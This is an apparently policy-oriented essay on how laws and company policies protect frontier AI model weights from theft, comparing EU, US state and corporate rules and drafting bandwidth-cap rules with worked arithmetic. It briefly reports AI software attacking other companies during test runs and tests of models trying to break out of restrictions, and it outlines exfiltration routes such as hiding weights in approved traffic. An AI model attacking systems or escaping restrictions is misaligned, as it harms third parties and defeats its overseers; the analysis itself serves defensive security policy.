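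A signatory that departs from a default control must use another that achieves the same objective. It explains its choice in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. Because it doesn't need permission first, this avoids the queue of requests that built up at TSA, but a poor substitute stays in place until the AI Office objects.

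Companies have the most discretion over red-teaming and confidential computing, the controls that matter most against strong attackers, because both are required only "as appropriate". A signatory needs outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and a company with weak security may be a poor judge of its own expertise.

The Code cites RAND's report only as an example. A company's report to the AI Office must explain how its security measures meet its goal, including how far they match international standards or guidance "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report". A company could still commit to a specific security level. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a sample framework in which an imaginary developer promises security that meets at least RAND's SL3 goals, and stronger security for riskier models.

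### When the European duties end or change

A model is exempt from the Code's security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But a developer's security duties can end as soon as another company publishes the weights of a more capable model. The exemption also includes no method for comparing two models when one is better at biology and the other at hacking.

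The Code deals with plans that go out of date better than TSA's directive does. A signatory must update its report at least every six months for its most capable models, with a few exceptions, and sooner if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons are mostly changes in the model, such as new tools or further training. None mentions better tools for attackers, although the general wording would cover them.

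The text of the Code could go out of date. The independent experts who led the drafting of this chapter recommended reviewing it regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Their statement, which appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also warned that the rules, which they wrote for about five to 15 developers, may come to cover many more. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the top group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and some estimates suggest that hundreds of models will pass that mark within a few years. Although the AI Office could read 15 security plans closely, it probably could not do the same for 200.

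Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Tech Policy Press. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the duties to protect weights. Meta did not sign, but it must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that its protection is adequate.

### California and New York

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for their most advanced models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover, among other subjects, how the developer protects unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

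The clause covers a disgruntled researcher as well as an outside hacker, which is broader than RAND's SL2. But it doesn't say how capable the thief might be, the same gap Dempsey found in TSA's duty to "prevent unauthorized access". A developer with SL2 controls and one with SL4 controls could both comply if each did what it had published.

California's law relies on publication because nobody has to approve a developer's framework, whereas TSA must approve a pipeline operator's plan. Outside engineers can read the framework and complain if it is weak, but developers may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Some redaction is reasonable, since a thief could use the details. The public will therefore probably see only general statements about how a company protects its weights.

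SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it counts the theft of weights as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer that finds a copy of its model on a foreign server may therefore not have to report it to California yet. Under the stricter EU Code, signatories have five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights.

New York's RAISE Act originally required a safety and security protocol with "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Legislators then amended the Act to bring it closer to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the required framework must now cover practices to secure unreleased weights, in wording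 that closely follows SB 53.

The change probably weakened New York's law in one respect. "Reasonable" is vague, but a regulator could have argued that a company's protections were unreasonable compared with those of its competitors. Under the amended version, the main question is whether the company did what it said in writing it would do.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must update their frameworks every year, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Pozza, Scott and White, lawyers at the same firm, note that developers have 72 hours to disclose an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

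### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois enacted SB 315 in the summer of 2026. From 1 January 2028, large developers must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including cybersecurity protections for model weights (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law's main addition is an annual audit. An independent auditor must examine whether the developer complied with the Act and assess its internal compliance controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). As of July 2026, no other US AI law required such an audit (DLA Piper, 2026).

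The auditor will have access to all necessary materials, so it can check what the public can't. If a company promises in its framework to review each quarter who has access to the weights, the auditor can ask for the last four reviews, and a missing one would be evidence that the company broke its promise. If the framework contains no such promise, the auditor has nothing to check on this point. The Twitter case suggests that this kind of audit can miss a lot.

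The quality of the audit also depends on whom the company hires. According to Greenberg Traurig, auditors must be free of financial conflicts and have "demonstrated frontier-model safety expertise". That expertise is useful for judging whether a model might help someone make a weapon, but an auditor could have it without knowing how to break into a network or spot a bribed employee. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report, so readers may learn whether anyone tested the security of the weights.

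### Federal proposals and the White House accord

Two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper reports that, under the draft, the federal government would license organisations to audit large developers, and the developers would hire the auditors. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar arrangement. Licensing could help with the problem of expertise, because the government could require auditors to show that they can test security. The federal proposal is still a discussion draft and may never become a bill.

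On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed President Trump's voluntary one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Each signatory promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the promises at length. They cover what a model might do, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking "in unintended ways", but don't include preventing theft of the model.

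The accord could still help protect weights, since a board committee and an outside auditor could also look at theft. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or test method, and that nobody can enforce it in court.

### The companies' own standards

Developers revise their policies often, so each description here applies to a dated version. In the three below, the companies chose different ways to define good enough security:

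| Policy | Names the attackers? | Lists controls? | Uses RAND's levels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, May 2025 | Yes | In outline | Cites the report as guidance |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Through RAND's levels | Few | Yes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | No, the company has to keep its own threat model | Yes | No |

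Google DeepMind ties RAND's security levels to what a model can do. It recommended roughly SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, SL3 for one that greatly speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that could fully automate that research. RAND left open which models need which level, and these recommendations are the clearest answer so far.

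RAND's second level doesn't cover insiders, so under this recommendation a developer whose model helps people make biological weapons could have no special protection against its own staff. Google DeepMind also argued that security at one company does much less good if its competitors don't adopt similar measures. A thief who can't steal from one developer may steal a similar model from another. That is a good argument for a law, since a company can't set its competitors' security.

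OpenAI's policy is closer to a list of measures. For models that reach its "High" category, it describes access management, several layers of defence, secure software development and regular checks by outside auditors. An auditor can check whether these exist, but has no standard for deciding how strong they should be because the policy doesn't specify an attacker.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL) group protections by how dangerous a model is. The ASL-3 policy named the attackers that Anthropic had to stop, including criminal groups and corporate spies, but left out states that target the company specifically.

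Anthropic rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In announcing it, Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 is not yet achievable. Anthropic also introduced a roadmap of safety and security goals. It reports progress on these goals publicly but does not regard them as hard commitments.

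Anthropic's point about SL5 is fair, because a promise that no company can keep is of little use. But calling a security measure a goal rather than a commitment could matter under SB 53. The law requires a developer to implement its published framework, and a developer that misses a goal in it probably hasn't broken the law.

### How Anthropic narrowed ASL-3

Anthropic changed its definition of ASL-3 security on 14 May 2025. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. It applied the standard as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant danger threshold.

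Before the change, the standard covered the company's employees in general. Afterwards, it covered only what Anthropic called basic insider risk. It excluded employees who had access to the systems that process the weights or could request it for a limited time, as well as employees working for a foreign state.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised Anthropic for quietly weakening the requirement just before the company had to meet it. He also suspected that many of its employees could get this kind of access, which would make the exception large. Anthropic did record the change in its published policy, so anyone who compared the two versions could see it.

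The policy's general reason for leaving the strongest attackers outside ASL-3 was that a model at this level should not add much to the harm they could already do. This makes sense for a state with its own weapons laboratories, but less sense for insiders, since an engineer who copies the weights could sell them to a group that has no laboratory.

A better practical argument for the change is that people who need the weights for their work are among the hardest to stop, and a company that can't yet stop them is more honest if it says so. Anthropic could have made this argument, kept the old definition and admitted that it did not yet meet it. Instead it changed the definition but kept the name ASL-3, so a reader who knew the old definition would have thought the new model was better protected than it was.

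The narrower standard also falls short of RAND's SL3, which requires that a developer can probably stop insiders. A statute that required "ASL-3 security" would have become weaker on 14 May 2025 without a vote by legislators. Nevada takes a similar risk with the card industry's standard, though a council of many companies writes that standard, whereas Anthropic writes the ASL-3 standard itself.

Existing laws would only partly prevent a repeat. Under SB 315, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the change within 30 days and justify it. That would make a quiet change harder, but the change would still be legal. The EU Code could do more, because it requires a signatory's Security Goal to include insider threats and makes no exception for staff with access. The AI Office would have to decide whether a goal that covers only some insiders is good enough.

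### What outsiders have been able to verify

Most outside checks so far compare documents with other documents. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, matched companies' public statements with each security and safety measure in a draft of the Code. Such a comparison can show whether a company has publicly promised to keep a register of its weights, but not whether it has kept the register up to date.

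On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand information, examine models, order corrections and fine developers, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A company can also be fined for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

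The Commission used the power within weeks. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays a report by Euractiv, the Commission asked developers for evidence of how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked how they physically protect their infrastructure, what access they give outside evaluators, and whether they act on the evaluators' advice.

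Commissioner Henna Virkkunen later told reporters that the security questions went to about ten companies and a separate set on copyright to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms. The experts wrote the Code for close to ten developers, so the Commission has probably sent the security questions to most of the relevant companies.

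The replies could be useful if the Commission asks for records as well as descriptions. For example, a list of everyone who can access the weights would show how many Anthropic employees fall under the 2025 exception. But a written reply is the company's own account, and the public is unlikely to see it because the Act protects confidential information.

The Commission is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German trade publication's summary of a Heise report. These tests could show whether a model tries to break out of its restrictions, but not whether a spy could copy it from the developer's servers. Testing for theft would take a red team inside the developer's network and people with the skill to judge the results. In 2025 the experts behind the Code urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to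 100 staff and to recruit as aggressively as the UK's AI Security Institute.

The best outside evidence about security at AI companies has come from accidents. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had to admit that their software had attacked other companies during test runs. Those attacks show that some of the companies' controls on their own models failed, but not that anyone could have taken the weights. The companies that were attacked had their own reasons to investigate, whereas a theft of weights would have no outside victim, so outsiders would probably hear of it only if the developer noticed and either chose or was required to tell them.

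## One duty for protecting weights, written three ways

Thieves can break into an AI developer in dozens of ways, but those who steal weights over a network all have to send the file out. A regulator could therefore write a duty about outgoing traffic without predicting how the thief gets in. Anthropic announced limits on this traffic in May 2025, when it released its first model under the ASL-3 standard. Its "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" restrict how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights.

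According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these limits are one of more than 100 new controls and are more experimental than most. Like the limit in the draft SL5 standard, they rely on the size of the weights. Frontier weights took up terabytes in 2024, so sending them out should show up as unusual traffic that security staff can block. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until even a thief who had taken over much of its network would find it very hard to get the weights out unnoticed. Setting up the limits also helped by making staff find out what data was leaving the company's systems.

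Anthropic did not publish the size of its limit, so the numbers below are illustrative. The three draft rules are also illustrative, and no government has proposed them. Each draft expresses the same duty to stop anyone from copying the weights out over the network.

### Three drafts

A prescriptive draft names the equipment and the limit:

> The developer must install a limiting device on every connection out of the systems that hold the weights. Together, the devices must let out no more than 5 gigabytes of unexplained traffic a day. Two members of the security staff must approve any exception, and each exception ends after 24 hours.

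"Unexplained" traffic means traffic the developer cannot match to an approved purpose, such as answering customers. The clause on exceptions adapts a control that Anthropic uses for access to the weights themselves. An employee has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

A performance-based draft sets a result and leaves out the equipment:

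> The developer must ensure that a thief who controls its internal network would need at least 200 days to send out the smallest usable copy of the weights. In a test theft, the developer must notice before a tenth of the file has left the network.

The developer could meet this by using limiting devices, reducing connections, or isolating the network from all others. The second sentence is there because a slow theft does as much harm as a fast one if nobody is watching.

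A management-based draft requires an assessment and a plan:

> The developer must list every route by which data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and assess how criminals, insiders and foreign intelligence services could use each one. It must write a plan to limit and monitor those routes, carry out the plan once the regulator has approved it, and test it every year.

This draft contains no number. The regulator decides how much protection is enough when it approves the plan, as TSA does for pipelines.

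### How long a copy takes

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, and the developer stores each one in 8 bits, or one byte. The weights then take up one terabyte, which is 1,000 gigabytes. A thief who could use the whole cap of 5 gigabytes a day would need 200 days to send them out. In general:

days to copy = (parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8) ÷ bytes allowed per day

Developers can store each parameter in fewer bits, which makes a model smaller and cheaper to run but usually a little worse. A thief with control of a server inside the network could do the same before sending anything. For the trillion-parameter model, that changes the result as follows:

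| Bits per parameter | Size of the copy | Days to copy at 5 GB a day | Daily cap that would take 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 400 | 10 GB |
| 8 | 1 TB | 200 | 5 GB |
| 4 | 500 GB | 100 | 2.5 GB |
| 2 | 250 GB | 50 | 1.25 GB |

If a regulator wrote a cap of 5 gigabytes a day into law so that copying the weights would take 200 days, the copying would take only 100 days once a 4-bit copy was good enough to steal, even though the developer was still complying. The cap could also become too strict. RAND expected frontier models to grow substantially, and a model with two trillion parameters at 8 bits would take 400 days to copy, twice as long as the regulator intended.

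The performance-based draft adjusts in both cases, because the developer must recalculate the cap whenever the smallest usable copy changes. But someone has to check what counts as usable, since a developer that wants more outgoing traffic has a reason to claim that its model is worthless at 4 bits. The regulator could ask it to compress the model to 4, 3 and 2 bits, run the same test questions on each version, and count as usable any version that keeps 90 percent of the original score. The 90 percent threshold is itself a judgement, because a thief who wants help with one kind of weapon might accept a model that has become much worse at everything else.

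Copies in several places cause a second problem. If a developer keeps the weights in three data centres and each has its own 5-gigabyte allowance, a thief can take a different third from each and finish in 67 days. The prescriptive draft therefore counts traffic from all the devices together. A rule would also have to cover the cloud companies that run models for developers. Anthropic's 2025 report lists controls that such partners must have, including multi-factor authentication and penetration testing. The list does not mention traffic limits, although Anthropic did not present it as complete.

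The hardest assumption behind this arithmetic is that the developer can tell a real answer from a disguised piece of the weights. A public service that sends a billion 1,000-word answers a day, at about 6 kilobytes each, produces about 6 terabytes of approved traffic daily. A thief who hid stolen data in that traffic, equal to 0.1 percent of the total, would get out about 6 gigabytes a day, more than the whole cap on unexplained traffic.

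### Testing the drafts

SL3 should stop a criminal syndicate or an insider, while SL5 is for top-priority operations by the most capable states. This is how the drafts compare at each level:

| Test | Level | Prescriptive draft | Performance-based draft | Management-based draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the rule state the level? | SL3 | Only through a calculation | Yes, in days | It names the attackers but not how much is enough |
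| | SL5 | Only through a calculation | Yes, but in years | It names the attackers but not how much is enough |
| Can an inspector check it? | SL3 | Yes | Yes, with private testers | The plan and the records |
| | SL5 | That the devices work in a test | Only the arithmetic | The plan and the records |
| Does it stay current? | Both | No | Yes, if someone rechecks the assumptions | Yes, if the regulator reopens plans |
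| Does it give time to build? | SL3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | SL5 | Yes, if the specification comes years ahead | Builders get too little guidance | It depends on the dates in the plan |
| What does it leave out? | Both | Disks, and data hidden in approved traffic | Disks, and methods the testers don't try | Whatever the developer overlooks |

### Against criminals and insiders

The performance-based draft expresses SL3 surprisingly well. RAND gave its third class of attacker several months, and 200 days is about six and a half months, so the copying alone would take up most or all of the operation. With the prescriptive draft's limit of five gigabytes a day, a reader would have to do the calculation to find out which attacker it should stop. The management-based draft names criminals and insiders, but two officials could disagree about whether a particular plan would stop them.

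An inspector can check compliance with the prescriptive draft in an afternoon by trying to send a 10-gigabyte file to an outside address and seeing whether the device blocks it. The inspector should also ask for the list of exceptions, because 40 open exceptions, for example, can make the cap much weaker than the rule intends. In 2025 Anthropic was still working on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, which is probably normal for a company that has just introduced so many controls.

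For the performance-based draft, the inspector needs testers as well as a calculator. Mitch and colleagues looked at several firms' websites and found that commercial testing teams typically work for two to three months. Even a team that broke in on the first morning could take only 450 gigabytes in 90 days at 5 gigabytes a day, less than half of a one-terabyte dummy file. If developers failed only when the whole file was taken, almost every developer would therefore pass. The draft instead asks whether the developer notices before a tenth of the file is gone, which takes 20 days at the full rate.

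A patient thief could send only one gigabyte a day to avoid attention. Testers using the same method would need 100 days to reach a tenth of the file and would run out of time, so the developer would pass. At SL3 this matters little, because the complete theft would take 1,000 days, far longer than a criminal group would have under RAND's definition. An insider is harder to account for, since an employee can stay for years.

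The limit on traffic also goes out of date more slowly than most controls. AI models have made break-ins much quicker and cheaper, but a faster break-in does not get more data through a connection capped at 5 gigabytes a day. A thief with a better AI model might find a flaw in the limiting device or a new way to disguise the data, so the developer still has to look for both. The regulator would mostly need to recheck compression and model size, perhaps once a year and whenever a developer releases a much larger model.

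Developers should not need very long to comply with any of the drafts at SL3. They would spend most of that time tracing their own traffic, because a cap that started before they had done so would block legitimate work. Anthropic still called its limits preliminary when it applied the standard. A regulator could give other developers a year to comply, and require them to measure and report their outgoing traffic for the first six months, before any cap applied. The regulator could then use those figures to choose the cap.

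The drafts agree about the numbers but still leave gaps. An engineer with access to the storage servers could avoid the 200-day delay by carrying the weights out on a one-terabyte drive, which fits in a pocket. A thief might also run the model where it is, with the safeguards turned off, instead of copying it. A good network limit makes these routes more attractive. The management-based draft is the easiest to widen, because the regulator could replace "data can leave" with "anyone could take or misuse the weights" and keep the same duty to assess and plan. The other two drafts would need a separate rule for disks, with a different measure.

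RAND pointed to one control that narrows several of these gaps. Most people and programs that use the weights do not need to read the whole file, so a developer can put it behind an interface that answers requests without giving out the weights. A regulator could reasonably require such an interface alongside any of the three drafts.

### Against a leading state

At SL5 the 200 days are no longer enough, because the attacker has years. If the regulator asked for three years, or 1,095 days, and assumed a 500-gigabyte 4-bit copy of the weights, the cap would be about 457 megabytes a day, or 5.3 kilobytes a second. The cap would have to cover all outgoing data, including answers to customers, because a capable state might hide the weights in approved traffic. The model could then send slightly less than one 1,000-word answer a second, which is far too little for a public service.

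A regulator can easily write that number down, but it is much harder to establish whether the limit would hold against an OC5 attacker, who might have tampered with the limiting device before the developer bought it. An inspector who measures the connection's speed learns only how the device behaves under normal conditions.

Private testers can't settle the question. An essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, co-written by people who defined RAND's levels, proposed that the National Security Agency (NSA), US Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' logins. The essay's reason is that commercial testers cannot replicate advanced state techniques. The idea is worth trying because government attackers would find weaknesses that nobody else could. But a quarterly exercise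 lasts at most three months, while a real OC5 operation can last years. At four exercises a year, it would also take almost 15 years to collect the 59 failed attacks in a row needed to rule out a success rate above one in 20, and the developer would have replaced the whole system several times by then.

The inspector at SL5 is therefore left mostly with controls and plans. This favours the prescriptive draft more than its record on pipelines would suggest, and the time needed for construction favours it further. According to IFP, no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and protect it from top-priority state operations, and the country would still be years away from having one if it needed it tomorrow. The essay sets out a sequence of three steps:

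- a feasibility study, which would look at whether existing government and commercial sites could be converted and draw up detailed construction requirements
- small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train them from scratch
- full-scale data centres, which the government would own and which would cost tens of billions of dollars

Architects need to know whether a room must block radio signals, how many doors it may have and which cables may enter it. A rule that specified only "three years to copy, starting in 2030" would leave each company to work this out alone, and a company that guessed wrong would find out after construction. Somebody has to issue specifications early, as the SL5 Task Force has begun to do with its draft standard.

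Early specifications can be wrong. A regulator could order expensive shielding against one kind of attack and then find that state attackers had switched to another. IFP proposes developing the tools now and deciding later whether to use them, which would keep SL5 as an option for the country without slowing developers today. Pilot sites would also help, because mistakes cost less in a small building. In an emergency, they could take in a model whose developer discovered only after training that it was dangerous enough to need SL5. Without such a site, the developer would have nowhere to move the model, whichever draft was in force.

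The performance-based draft is still useful at this level. A regulator could announce that the minimum time to copy the weights will rise from 200 days to 1,095 on a fixed date several years ahead, and publish building specifications that it will accept as one way to comply. Chipmakers and construction firms would have a target, and a developer with a better design could propose it. The US set a similar long-term target for car emissions in 1970.

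### Who could inspect

Mitch and colleagues drew four elements from the security programmes they studied: leadership with enough capacity, clear security requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. The traffic limit is mainly a security requirement, so a government would still need the other three.

Regulators have often lacked capacity. US health privacy law covers more than a million organisations, but the office that enforces it lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 and at one point had only 60. A regulator of frontier developers would have a handful of companies to watch, so 60 people would be plenty if they had the right skills. Agency staff could check the devices, read the plans and redo the calculations. But Mitch and colleagues warn that the government may lack the expertise to keep up with AI systems, and staff who can judge whether a compressed model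 is still usable could earn far more at the companies they inspect.

Private assessors could do the routine work. The US programme that approves cloud services for government accredits such firms and lets each cloud company choose one. This arrangement would suit the prescriptive draft and the test thefts at SL3. But an assessor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and accreditation doesn't guarantee competence. Researchers tested the scanning tools used to check compliance with the payment card industry's security standard and found that some missed known flaws, so some businesses were certified despite serious weaknesses.

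A regulator could give some of these auditors security clearances so they could use classified reports about how states attack. The agency that runs US clearance checks already has a backlog, and only US citizens can get clearances. But there are so few developers that the auditors might number only in the dozens.

Government red teams come closest to a real SL4 or SL5 attacker. CISA's team once spent eight months on one federal agency, including nearly 200 days of testing, about as long as the theft in the performance-based draft would take. The NSA and CISA offer such tests free to some private companies. But these teams are short-staffed, and CISA's shrank in early 2025. Mitch and colleagues also expect developers to worry about letting government hackers near their intellectual property. They suggest starting with a joint exercise, in which the company's defenders watch the attackers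 at work.

An **embedded evaluator**, an outsider who works inside the developer for months at a time, could see things that a yearly visit would miss, such as engineers asking for an exception to the traffic limit every Friday. But an evaluator who gets to know the staff may become reluctant to report them, so the regulator would need to rotate the evaluators and pay them. Spies could also target anyone with access. To check the traffic limit, an evaluator needs the logs, the list of exceptions and the device settings, but doesn't need access to the weights.

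Enforcement would need more care than in most industries. In their example of a government-run programme, Mitch and colleagues suggest giving a developer 30 days to fix a critical security failure and 90 days for a moderate one, with fines starting at $10 million for failing to fix the worst problems. Thirty days would be reasonable for a missing inventory, but far too long if a limiting device broke and let everything through on a connection of 10 gigabits a second. A thief could then send out one terabyte in about 13 minutes. The rule should require the developer to cut the connection immediately and restore it only when the device works again. Mitch and colleagues also propose powers to halt training or deployment for repeated or severe violations, but a regulator that had to establish a violation first would be far too slow.

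Their example programme would require every covered developer to follow fixed controls at roughly SL3, and developers of the riskiest models to also meet outcome standards at roughly SL3 to SL4. The fixed controls fit the tests above. The sample outcome standard, which tells developers to prevent sophisticated state attackers from accessing the weights, is weaker. It specifies the attacker, which TSA never did, but includes nothing measurable. Setting a minimum number of days that copying the weights must take would improve it, at least for theft over a network.

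A separate proposal covers companies that sell AI to the government. Developers whose models handle secret data would need protection equivalent to SL5 to keep their authorisation. As the customer, the government can pay for the building and send its own people to inspect it, which solves two of the problems above. But a developer could avoid the duty by not bidding for secret work, even if its model would be just as dangerous if stolen.

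These proposals are informed guesses. Mitch and colleagues could not tell which existing programmes produce the best security, because so little data is public, and few of their interviewees were current employees of AI developers. Regulators also have no settled technical standard to cite. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 of RAND's measures with five existing sets of controls and found that limits on outgoing data were among the measures without a standard. They recommended pilot projects and interim guidance while one is developed. That seems sensible, because the best-known user of these limits still described them as experimental in 2025.

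### Where pipelines are a poor guide

TSA wanted to keep fuel flowing, so every control it ordered had to be safe for a running pipeline. The duty on weights is meant to prevent theft, so a failed control should behave differently. If a security device on a pipeline's control network fails, operators may want it to let commands through, because a valve that stops responding can be dangerous. If a traffic limiter fails at an AI developer, it should shut the connection. Customers would lose access to the model for a while, which could be expensive for businesses that depend on it, but the developer can restore the service and cannot recover a stolen copy. Exceptions for safety or continuity were reasonable for pipelines, but they would be dangerous in this rule if the developer could grant them to itself.

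Pipeline operators also differ from each other far more than AI developers do. A few frontier developers keep their weights on similar servers in a small number of buildings, so the regulator could measure each developer's traffic and set a separate cap for each one. Doing the same for pipeline operators would have been a huge task for TSA.

The work isn't easy even with so few firms, because they change so quickly. A pipeline operator can spread its assessments over three years and still find mostly the same equipment at the end. In that time, an AI developer might replace its models, chips and cloud providers. A limit on copying time must be checked again with each major model, and the developer's list of routes must be checked with each new data centre or partner. The 50 days that TSA allows for reporting a permanent change would be much too long for a new connection to the weights.

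The regulator would also have to decide what to publish. The cap could be public, because the calculation assumes that the thief knows it and uses all of it. The alarm thresholds should stay secret, since a thief who knew them could keep just below them.

Reporting on results is more awkward when a rule covers few developers. Mitch and colleagues suggest a yearly public report on common security failures that leaves out the developers' names. A report that three of 100 pipeline operators had failed a test would identify nobody. If there were only five developers, employees, competitors and foreign intelligence services could probably guess which ones had failed, and the intelligence services would know which to target first. The regulator could leave out a weakness until the developer had fixed it.
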